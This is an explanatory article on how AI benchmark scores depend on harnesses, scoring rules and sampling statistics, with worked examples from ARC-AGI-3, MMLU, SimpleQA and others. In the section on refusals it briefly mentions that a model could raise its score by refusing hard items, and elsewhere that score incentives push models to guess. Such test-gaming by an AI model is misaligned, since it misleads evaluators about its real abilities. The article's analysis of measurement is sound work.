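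At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.5% on the semi-private games. A model could get that score by matching the baseline on the easy first level of one five-level game in every 13 and completing nothing else. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

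### Why the same model scores 70% and 100%

The low scores were partly due to the harness. Reasoning models write out private working before each reply, and the official harness deleted this working after every move, so in effect the model had to work out the game again on every turn. It still had its earlier moves and the short notes in its replies, but once this record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest parts disappeared too.

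OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings that its products use. One kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarized old material, which the official harness deleted. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the settings are a convincing explanation for the rise because the model and the games stayed the same.

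The news site The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its approach as the fairest way to compare companies. ARC Prize later began to publish results from both setups. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features from the model's developer to preserve the model's private reasoning and summarize long histories. The scores below are for the semi-private games and come from Faisal and, for GPT-6 Astra, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

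| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score given |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it could use the memory features it normally has, which means it can learn these games about as efficiently as the human baseline, or better. It scored 70.3% when it had to record everything useful in its own notes. Slow play also lowers the score, so 70.3% doesn't mean that the model failed 30% of the games.

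The adapted score is the better guide to what the model can do in practice. It is also closer to the human test, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of special setups in general. In its early trials, a harness researchers had built around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. But that harness included strategies for those games, whereas the Provider Adapter only manages memory and would work the same way on any long task.

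The Standard harness is useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but those conditions affect some models more than others. A model that writes good notes loses less than one that depends on its private reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's results on the Standard harness suggest this, since it scored 35.2% with private reasoning switched off and only 17.5% with a low amount of it. Without private reasoning, the model may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept.

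Comparisons across the two columns are misleading. On the same harness, Gemini 4 Argon scores 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although its 97.5% in one column is higher than Claude's 81.2% in the other. The harness also can't explain most of the progress since launch, because OpenAI's models improved from 0.2% to 70.3% in about eight months with the minimal interface.

With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 is saturated, but the Standard harness still separates the leading models. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027.

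### The price of secrecy and expert writing

Keeping test items hidden makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the items for mistakes. Testing a company's model over the internet requires sending the items to that company's servers, so ARC Prize calls one of its hidden sets semi-private. Its fully private set is safer because competition entries run offline on the organizers' hardware, but this excludes the leading commercial models, whose developers don't hand over copies.

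Scores in the offline competition therefore reflect the builder's engineering as well as the model's reasoning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. Frieder compressed an open model to fit on a single graphics card and had it test ideas about each game and save the confirmed rules in files.

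Performance on a benchmark's public examples may not predict performance on its hidden items. According to ARC Prize, one ARC-AGI-3 competitor found that results on the public games were not a reliable predictor of the leaderboard score. The mismatch is partly deliberate, because the hidden games are harder and use different rules.

Original items are also expensive, so the tests that are hardest to memorize tend to be small. At a 2025 meeting, Epoch AI offered mathematicians $7,500 for each new problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. At that price, 50 problems would cost $375,000, and halving the standard error would take 200 problems, at $1.5 million. Running the test can be expensive too. Running GPT-6 Astra on 55 ARC-AGI-3 games, for a score of 62.7%, cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game.

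The next table shows how much a score of 80% on each test would typically vary by chance. The calculation treats the items as independent, which makes BIG-Bench Hard scores look more precise than they are, because the test's items come from only 23 tasks.

| Test | Scored items | Availability | Standard error at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | Public | 0.5 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | Public | 0.6 points |
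| GSM8K | 1,319 | Public | 1.1 points |
| ARC-AGI-2, private set | 120 | Hidden | 3.7 points |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | 55 | Mostly hidden | Up to 5.4 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original version | 50 | Mostly hidden | 5.7 points |
| AIME, one year | 30 | Public after the contest | 7.3 points |

The ARC-AGI-3 figure is an upper limit because a model can earn partial credit on a game, which usually makes the scores less spread out than if each were 0 or 1. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness comes from only 55 games, and another 55 might give a noticeably different gap.

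The three large public tests give precise scores, but leading models have saturated them and could have seen the answers. The small tests are better protected, or at least newer, but their results are less certain. A designer with a fixed budget must choose between more items and better ones. For a reasoning test, better items are usually worth the loss of precision, because thousands of problems that a model can recall would only measure its memory more precisely.

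## How answers are turned into scores

The rules for turning a model's responses into a score can change the result by tens of points even when the model and the items stay the same.

### Comparing the probabilities of the options

A harness can score a multiple-choice item without having the model write anything. It computes the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

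Some harnesses list the options in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Others leave out the list and compare the probabilities of each option's full text as a continuation of the question. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on 13 small Norwegian and Finnish models at different stages of training. Comparing full text tracked the small models' progress better, while comparing letters worked increasingly well for larger models. A small model may assign the highest probability to the correct text but be unable to match that text to its letter.

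Comparing the probabilities of the options' full text favours short options. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it usually falls with every added token. Suppose the question is why the sky is blue, and the model gives the one-token option "Pollution" a probability of 0.01. The correct option, "Air scatters blue light more than red", has seven tokens. If each has a probability of 0.4, the phrase has a probability of 0.4⁷, or about 0.0016, so the harness picks "Pollution".

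Length normalisation instead compares the average probability per token. Harnesses add up the logarithms of the probabilities and divide by the number of tokens. The correct option then has the higher score, 0.4 to 0.01. But models split text into tokens differently, so two models that gave every text the same probability could still get different scores. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind a widely used harness, explains in *multiple choice normalization* that its harness divides by the number of bytes (roughly the number of characters) for this reason. Another method divides an option's probability by its probability without the question, so that a phrase gets no credit just for being common.

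Normalisation can also overcorrect. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that it often favours long options. In "the United States of America", for instance, the last words are almost certain given the first ones, which raises the average whether or not the answer is correct.

A harness that compares only the permitted options always gets an answer, even if the model would have written something else. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a reading-comprehension question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case the model was almost certain to begin with "A", its own answer to the reading question, and the five numbers together had a probability of about 5 in a trillion. The scoring code still rescaled those five probabilities to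 total 100% and produced a forecast. Across three models, such forecasts predicted a reader's success no better than chance. A tester can detect this by recording the total probability of the permitted options before rescaling.

### Extracting the answer from written text

Testers of leading models usually let the model write its answer, partly because many companies don't reveal token probabilities. The harness then has to find the choice in the text. A program that converts the reply to capitals and takes the first standalone A, B, C or D would extract A from "It's a close call, but C". According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of answer-checking programs, the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

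*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a second language model to find the final choice in the tested model's reply, and instructs it not to solve the question itself. The second model can also report that the reply contains no clear answer or several conflicting ones. The tester then knows how often the tested model made a clear choice as well as how often it was right.

### One benchmark, several scores

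In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in its own paper. Hugging Face ran the same models through three programs meant to run MMLU, and its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the scoring code.

| Model | Original code: compares the four letters | Stanford's HELM: model writes a letter | EleutherAI's harness: compares letter plus full text |
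|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B by 4 points on EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used, but lost by 7 or 8 points on the other two programs. The difference probably arose because the harness compared the full text of the answers. The prompts also differed slightly, but the two programs that used only the answer letters nearly agreed despite their different prompts. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their code to match the original program.

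Such differences still exist. *SafetyRepro* (2026) reports that three widely used testing programs score TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, in three different ways.

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 open models on the same 3,679 items under 26 setups. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89% depending on the setup. It ranked first in the standard setup, where it wrote the letter of its chosen answer, but ninth or tenth when the harness compared the probabilities of the full answers. Mixtral 8x7B went from eleventh to one of the top two.

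These results probably exaggerate the problem for leading models. The two setups based on probabilities didn't show the model the options, so an item such as "Which of these is a mammal?" became a different question. The other setups limited replies to eight tokens, which left no room for reasoning, and marked any reply the harness couldn't parse as wrong. Still, a tester might reasonably use any of these setups, and readers can't tell from a published percentage alone which one produced it.

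### Checking free answers

*Lessons from the Trenches* (2024) explains that multiple choice is popular largely because free text is hard to grade. Exact match, the strictest grading method, takes little compute and is predictable, but it rejects correct answers written in another form. Examples in *TinyV* (2025) include rejecting "f(x)=2x" when the answer key has extra spaces, and ∞ when the key has +∞.

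Harnesses usually ignore spacing, capitalization and punctuation when comparing an answer with the key, but looser matching can accept wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, rechecked a free-text test and found that the grading code had wrongly rejected (1+√5)/2 because the key was "golden ratio", and wrongly accepted 2.7141 for 2.7183. Of the 168 answers the code had marked wrong, 83 were right.

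Numerical comparison ignores how a number is written and often allows a small rounding error. That allowance is harmful when the answer must be an exact whole number. *Checking the Checkers* describes a program that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. This would not affect scores on AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, but it could give credit for wrong answers on FrontierMath.

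For formulas, a symbolic checker converts the model's answer and the key into mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equivalent, for example by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. It can accept x² + 2x + 1 when the key is (x + 1)². One of the three mathematics checkers compared in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) instead relies mainly on matching strings.

When rule-based checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers they accept are correct, but that they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general-science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. These rejections lower scores, especially for models that write answers in an unusual format. In 2025, Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models on its leaderboard with a better mathematics checker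 (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*).

For coding items, the harness runs the model's program on a set of tests and usually gives credit only if it passes them all. Faulty programs can pass weak tests. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the program starts from 0 and replaces it whenever it meets a larger number. The program passes every test whose list includes a positive number, but for a list containing only −3 and −1 it returns 0 instead of −1. Tests can also be too strict and reject a working program because, say, its error message is worded differently from the one in the test.

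### Partial credit and model judges

Longer answers often deserve partial credit. A rubric lists what an answer must contain to earn each point. For a question about solar eclipses, it might give one point for stating that the Moon passes between the Sun and the Earth, and another for explaining why eclipses don't happen every month. The grader can be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers.

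A judge model can misapply the rubric. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers to a Brazilian bar exam and gave 2.0 points for a question worth at most 1.25, because it added up two parts of the answer when it was supposed to grade only one. The total came to 10.35 out of 10. A harness can easily catch a score above the maximum, but the same mistake on a weaker answer would have produced a score that looked normal.

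Judges also grade short answers, as on SimpleQA, and do much better when they have the correct answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that recent models given the correct answer agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, whereas judges without it did poorly. But judges can be too generous. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct.

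### Refusals, timeouts and unreadable replies

A model may refuse to answer, run out of time or tokens, or write something the harness can't parse. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 items right and 20 wrong, and gives no usable answer to 10. Its score is 70% if the harness counts those 10 as wrong, and 78% (70 of 90) if it leaves them out.

Counting refusals and unreadable replies as wrong is usually fairer, because otherwise a model could raise its score by refusing the hard items. Timeouts are harder to judge because either the model or the server may be slow. A server error has nothing to do with the model's ability, so the tester should send the item again. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before it publishes a score. But when it compared companies that host open models, it tried each item up to three times and counted any remaining error as wrong.

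Testers sometimes can't run every item in a benchmark. When OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems. A model that solves 334 problems scores 70.0% if the 23 missing problems are excluded, but 66.8% if they are counted as failures.

Miscounting missing answers can create a false finding. In an earlier version of Cacioli's study, DeepSeek-R1 declined 71 of 72 free-text questions, and the harness recorded each refusal as a confident wrong answer. This made the model appear more confident when it was wrong. Cacioli corrected the result, and now excludes non-answers and reports how many there were.

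### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and blindly guesses the rest scores 70%. To work backwards from the score, let *b* be the score expected from blind guessing:

share known = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*) = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

The formula assumes that the model either answers an item correctly without guessing or guesses at random among all the options. If it answers 60% of items correctly without guessing and guesses between two of the four options on the rest, it scores 80% on average, and the formula gives 73% rather than 60%. A model can also score below chance, as Yi-34B-Chat did on GPQA Diamond because of its formatting, and the formula then gives a negative number.

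On a single benchmark, the correction doesn't change the models' ranking. It mainly helps when a tester averages benchmarks with different numbers of options. It also increases the standard error by the same factor as the gaps between scores, so with four options a standard error of 3 points becomes 4.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Some exams deduct points for wrong answers so that guessing doesn't raise the score on average. With four options, the deduction is a third of a point. A blind guess then gains a point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point three-quarters of the time, which averages zero. On 100 questions, a model that knew 60 answers and guessed the rest would on average get 70 right and 30 wrong, and score 60.

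Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models make things up, because developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. They proposed telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If a model has a chance *q* of being right, answering earns *q* − 3(1 − *q*) points on average, which is positive only when *q* is above 75%. For a general threshold *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer is *t*/(1 − *t*).

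OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors worked, illustrated the argument with SimpleQA results from two of its models. The last two rows follow from the first three.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right minus wrong | −51 | −4 |
| F-score | 24% | 30% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on ordinary accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer reverses the order, as does using the F-score, one of SimpleQA's own measures. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model got right and the share of attempted questions it got right. The second share alone would be easy to game, because a model could score 100% by answering only one question it was sure of.

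Most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give no credit for declining to answer. The table is evidence that this incentive doesn't always determine how developers train models, since OpenAI trained one that declined half the questions. The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how the model will be used, because a wrong drug dose is much worse than no answer, while a wrong suggestion for a book title does almost no harm.

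### Calibration error

A tester can also prompt the model for a confidence level with each answer. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. To measure calibration error, the tester groups the answers by confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

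Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), and answers 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right (50%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points. Some papers square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more influence. By that measure, leading models had calibration errors above 70 points on Humanity's Last Exam at its launch, because they were wrong on most questions but reported high confidence.

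A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 70% of all questions right and always reports 70% confidence has no calibration error. The harness can also distort the result. In Cacioli's data for one model, 980 of 1,500 confidence values were a default of 50 that the harness had filled in when it couldn't find a number in the reply.

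### Scoring several answers to the same item

When a model answers an item several times, the tester has to choose what to count. For code, testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. They usually estimate it by collecting *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, and counting the number *c* that are correct. OpenAI researchers introduced this method in 2021 with the coding benchmark HumanEval.

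Imagine drawing *k* of those *n* answers at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible draws, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A draw fails only if all its answers come from the *n* − *c* wrong ones, which can happen in C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ways. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If 3 of 10 answers are correct and *k* = 5, there are 252 possible draws. All five answers are wrong in 21 of them, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. If fewer than *k* answers are wrong, pass@k is 1.

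A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, uses the observed success rate *c*/*n*. In this example it gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832. The simpler formula's estimates are too low on average because it treats the draws as if the same wrong answer could come up twice. Suppose a model is right half the time, so its true pass@2 is 0.75. A tester who collects two answers will find none, one or both correct with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The simpler formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for an average of 0.625 when weighted by their probabilities. The formula based on draws gives 0, 1 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.75.

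The other common scores reward different things:

- Average accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Its expected value stays the same however many answers the tester collects, though more answers make it less noisy.
- A majority vote takes the most common answer and scores only that. It helps when the model's mistakes are scattered, and hurts when the model keeps making the same mistake.
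- The chance that all *k* answers are correct measures reliability. Its estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), so 3 correct answers out of 10 give 3/45, or 6.7%, for *k* = 2.

These scores can rank two models differently. Suppose each item has only two possible answers. Model A has a 50% chance of answering any item correctly, while model B always gets 60% of the items right and always gets the rest wrong.

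| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 60% |
| Majority vote of 5 | 50% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 97% | 60% |
| All 5 correct | 3% | 60% |

In the results of *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark of 21 biology data-analysis tasks, the ranking of two models depends on how repeated attempts are scored. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempted every task three times in the same harness, and each succeeded six times in total. GPT-5.4 solved six different tasks once each, while Claude solved one task three times, another twice and a third once. GPT-5.4 therefore leads 6 to 3 on tasks solved at least once, and Claude leads 2 to 0 on tasks solved at least twice. With so few tasks, either lead could be luck.

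The best choice depends on how people will use the model. pass@k suits work in which something else, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct answer. It is a poor measure for multiple choice, where random guessing among four options gives a pass@5 of 76%. For a model that works unsupervised, the chance that all k answers are correct is more relevant.

Comparing scores obtained by different methods is misleading. In 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, ahead of GPT-4's 86.4%. Gemini's score used 32 reasoning attempts per item and a form of majority vote, while GPT-4's used one direct answer after five worked examples. Tested the same way as GPT-4, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites this comparison as an example of why published MMLU scores were hard to compare, and reports results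 obtained with the same prompts for every model.

### Averaging over items or subjects

A benchmark with several subjects also needs a rule for combining the results into one score. Averaging over all questions weights each question equally, so subjects with more questions count for more. The alternative is to compute a score for each subject and average those scores, which weights each subject equally. Professional law makes up about 11% of MMLU's test questions, but as one of 57 subjects it has a weight of under 2% in a subject average.

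Suppose a benchmark has 900 law items and 100 algebra items. Model A gets 60% of the law items and 90% of the algebra items right, and model B gets 70% of each. B leads by 70% to 63% when the tester averages over items, but A leads by 75% to 70% when the tester averages over subjects. An item average makes sense if the mix of questions reflects what people will ask. If the number of items in each subject depends on which exams were easy to find, as it partly does in MMLU, a subject average is easier to defend. But it gives small subjects the same weight as large ones, even though their scores are less certain.

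Several defensible choices about how to test and score models can together change how the models rank. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models under two setups that differed in how they presented the options, computed the scores and averaged over tasks. The second setup reversed the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of models. The models differed only in their training data, so a developer who used the scores from one setup to choose a dataset would have picked the one that came last in the other.

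## What sampling theory says about one model's score

Sampling theory is the part of statistics that describes how far an estimate from a limited number of observations is likely to be from the true value. Testers can use it to put an error bar on a benchmark score without further experiments, given some assumptions about where the items and answers came from. The size of the error bar depends on which true value the tester wants to estimate.

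Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 60 of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, because another run would give the same result. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, because another 100 questions of the same kind might be easier or harder for the model.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a driving test with public questions and a set of important unsolved problems as cases where only the specific questions matter. People use most benchmarks to learn about an ability that extends beyond the questions, so generalized accuracy is usually the right target.

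### Expected value plus chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes a model's score on an item as

s = x + e

Here x is the item's expected score, the average the model would get if it answered that item an unlimited number of times. The chance part, e, is the model's actual score minus x. If a model gets an item right 70% of the time, x is 0.7, and e is +0.3 after a right answer and −0.7 after a wrong one. The average of e is zero, and its variance, σ², is x(1 − x) for an item scored 0 or 1, which is 0.21 in this example.

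Miller treats the n items in a benchmark as independent random draws from a huge, unseen population of questions. The average of x over that population is the generalized accuracy. A single score then varies for two reasons: the draw might produce an easy or a hard item, and the model might be lucky or unlucky on it. Since e averages zero on every item, the two variances simply add:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²]

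Var(x) measures how much expected scores differ between items, and E[σ²] is the average chance variance per item. If the model answers each item K times and the tester averages the results, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the chance variance falls to E[σ²]/K. The expected scores stay the same, so Var(x) does too. Averaging over n independent items then divides everything by n:

Var(mean) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

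The standard error for generalized accuracy is the square root of this variance. For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so the Var(x) term disappears and the variance is E[σ²]/(nK).

### Standard errors from a single run

With one answer per item, a tester can estimate the whole of Var(s) from the scatter of the scores. If s̄ is the average score, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

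This is the calculation from the 30-item example, except that it divides the sum of squares by n − 1 instead of n. The change corrects for the fact that scores lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, and it hardly matters on a large benchmark. When every score is 0 or 1, the formula is practically the same as

SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n )

A model that scores 90% on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or 2.1 points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 86% to 94%. A model that scores 50% on the 2,500 public items of Humanity's Last Exam has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,500), or 1.0 point, and an interval from 48% to 52%. The second error is smaller because the test has over twelve times as many items, even though the error for a given number of items is largest at a score of 50%. Both intervals assume that the average score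 is normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that this assumption can make intervals much too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

The shorter formula is wrong for partial credit. If a model earned half a point on every item, the scores would not vary, so the general formula would give a standard error of zero, while the shorter one would give its largest possible value. Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the shorter formula throughout, which probably made some of its intervals too wide.

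When NIST applied the simple formula to results on GPQA Diamond, the intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

### Why benchmark accuracy needs at least two answers per item

Two hypothetical models each score 50% on 100 items, with one answer per item. Model A always gets the same 50 items right and the rest wrong, while Model B has a 50% chance of getting each item right. On another run, A would score exactly 50% again, but B's score would typically move by about 5 points. The item scores from the first run can't show which model is which, because both sets contain fifty ones and fifty zeros.

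A second answer to every item separates the two. A's second answers all score the same as its first ones, while B's differ on about half of the items. With K answers per item, of which a share p̂ are right, the estimate of the item's chance variance is

K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

The tester averages this over the items to estimate E[σ²]. With two answers, an item contributes 0.5 if one is right and the other wrong, and 0 otherwise. If 20 of 100 items have one right and one wrong answer, the estimate is 0.10, and the two-run average estimates benchmark accuracy with a standard error of √(0.10 / 200), or 2.2 points. The factor K/(K − 1) corrects for the tendency of a few answers to understate how variable the model is. Without it, the estimate from two answers would be half the true value on average. With one answer, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

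Some testers instead measure how much the total score varies between a few runs. This estimates the same quantity but ignores most of the data. In Wang's example, a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly and answers all of them five times. The estimate from the five totals has about 500 times the variance of the estimate from item-level results.

The main reason for repeated sampling is to measure chance variance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) reached the same view in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* after running 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On their benchmark, repeats made the estimate of generalized accuracy only slightly more precise, but the team could not have measured the chance variance without them.

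### How many answers to collect

Repeats reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy only up to a point, because they do not change Var(x). Miller gives an example with uniform difficulty, where expected scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so a single answer has a total variance of 1/4. Two answers per item reduce the total variance by a third, to 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Four answers halve it, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

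The next table applies the example to a benchmark with 198 items.

| Answers per item | Cut in total variance | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 2 | One-third | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |
| 4 | One-half | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 6 | Five-ninths | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Unlimited | Two-thirds | 2.1 points | 0 |

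Miller's rule is to increase K until E[σ²]/K is small compared with Var(x), then stop. This makes sense for generalized accuracy, but a tester interested only in benchmark accuracy gains from every extra answer.

Repeating each question often helps less on real benchmarks than in the uniform example, because many items are either easy or far too hard for a given model. In Zhou and colleagues' data, about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five attempts, and even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%. They used a low temperature of 0.3, and repeats should help more at higher temperatures.

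If new items were free, it would always be better to add items than to repeat old ones. In the uniform example, 400 answers spread over 400 items give a standard error of 2.5 points, while 200 items answered twice give 2.9. But good items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the best K for a fixed budget when a new item costs c times as much as one answer:

K = √( c × E[σ²] / Var(x) )

If an item costs as much as 50 answers, the best number of answers per item (K) is 10 in the uniform example and about 4 on the programming problems. The standard error changes slowly near the best K, so the exact choice isn't critical.

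K can also differ between items. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, treat the items as fixed and choose which item to repeat after each answer. They wanted to know how many items a model passes with more than a given probability, such as 95%. An item that the model has failed nine times out of ten is clearly below that level, so repeating it is a waste. On two small benchmarks for AI agents, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than repeating every item equally often. It helped little on a set of harmful requests, because the model treated nearly every request the same way each time it was repeated.

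### Why answers to the same item can't be pooled

Consider a model that answers the same 100 items ten times and always gets the same half right. Its standard error is 5 points for generalized accuracy, since the repeats add no information about other questions, and zero for benchmark accuracy, since its score on these items never varies. Pooling the 1,000 answers and using n = 1,000 in the formula for 0/1 scores gives 1.6 points, which is wrong for both.

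The formula treats the 1,000 answers as independent, but ten answers to one item share the same x. If that item happens to be easy, all ten are likely to be right. Let ρ be the share of a single answer's variance that comes from differences between items, or Var(x) / (Var(x) + E[σ²]). For generalized accuracy, pooling then makes the interval too narrow by a factor of

√( 1 + (K − 1)ρ )

In the uniform example ρ is 1/3, so with ten answers per item the pooled interval is half as wide as it should be. In their five runs, Zhou and colleagues found that the median model's pooled interval was too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the fixed set. To avoid this, a tester can average the K answers to each item, then apply the general formula to the n averages.

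### When items come in groups

Miller's basic formula also requires the items to be independent, but many are not. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get most of the questions about it wrong, so another question on the same passage adds less information than a question on a new one.

The correction follows from how variances add. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a term for every pair of items, which is positive if their scores tend to be high or low together. For independent items the pair terms are zero on average, so the usual formula leaves them out. For clustered items, Miller puts back the terms for pairs in the same cluster:

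SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j that share a cluster. If both scores are above or both below the average, the product of their deviations from it is positive and increases the standard error. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays close to the ordinary one.

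Suppose a model scores 50% on 100 items that come in 50 pairs, and both items in a pair always get the same score. If the items were independent, the variance of the mean would be 0.25/100, or 0.0025. The covariance within pairs adds to this. Each pair contributes 0.5 × 0.5 twice, once in each order, so the sum over all pairs is 25, and dividing by 100² gives another 0.0025. The total variance of 0.005 raises the standard error from 5.0 to 7.1 percentage points, the same as for 50 independent items, because the second item in each pair adds no information.

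Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the number of independent questions that would have produced the same standard error, which follows from the ratio of the two.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | About 1,030 |
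| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | About 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | About 2,900 |

MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. RACE-H, another reading-comprehension test, has only three or four questions per passage, and scores on questions about the same passage were barely correlated. By this measure, RACE-H is more informative than DROP, which has nearly three times as many questions. The ratios come from particular models and could differ for others, so a tester should recalculate the correction for each model. Miller thinks the Llama 3 report's intervals on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow because Meta didn't correct for related questions.

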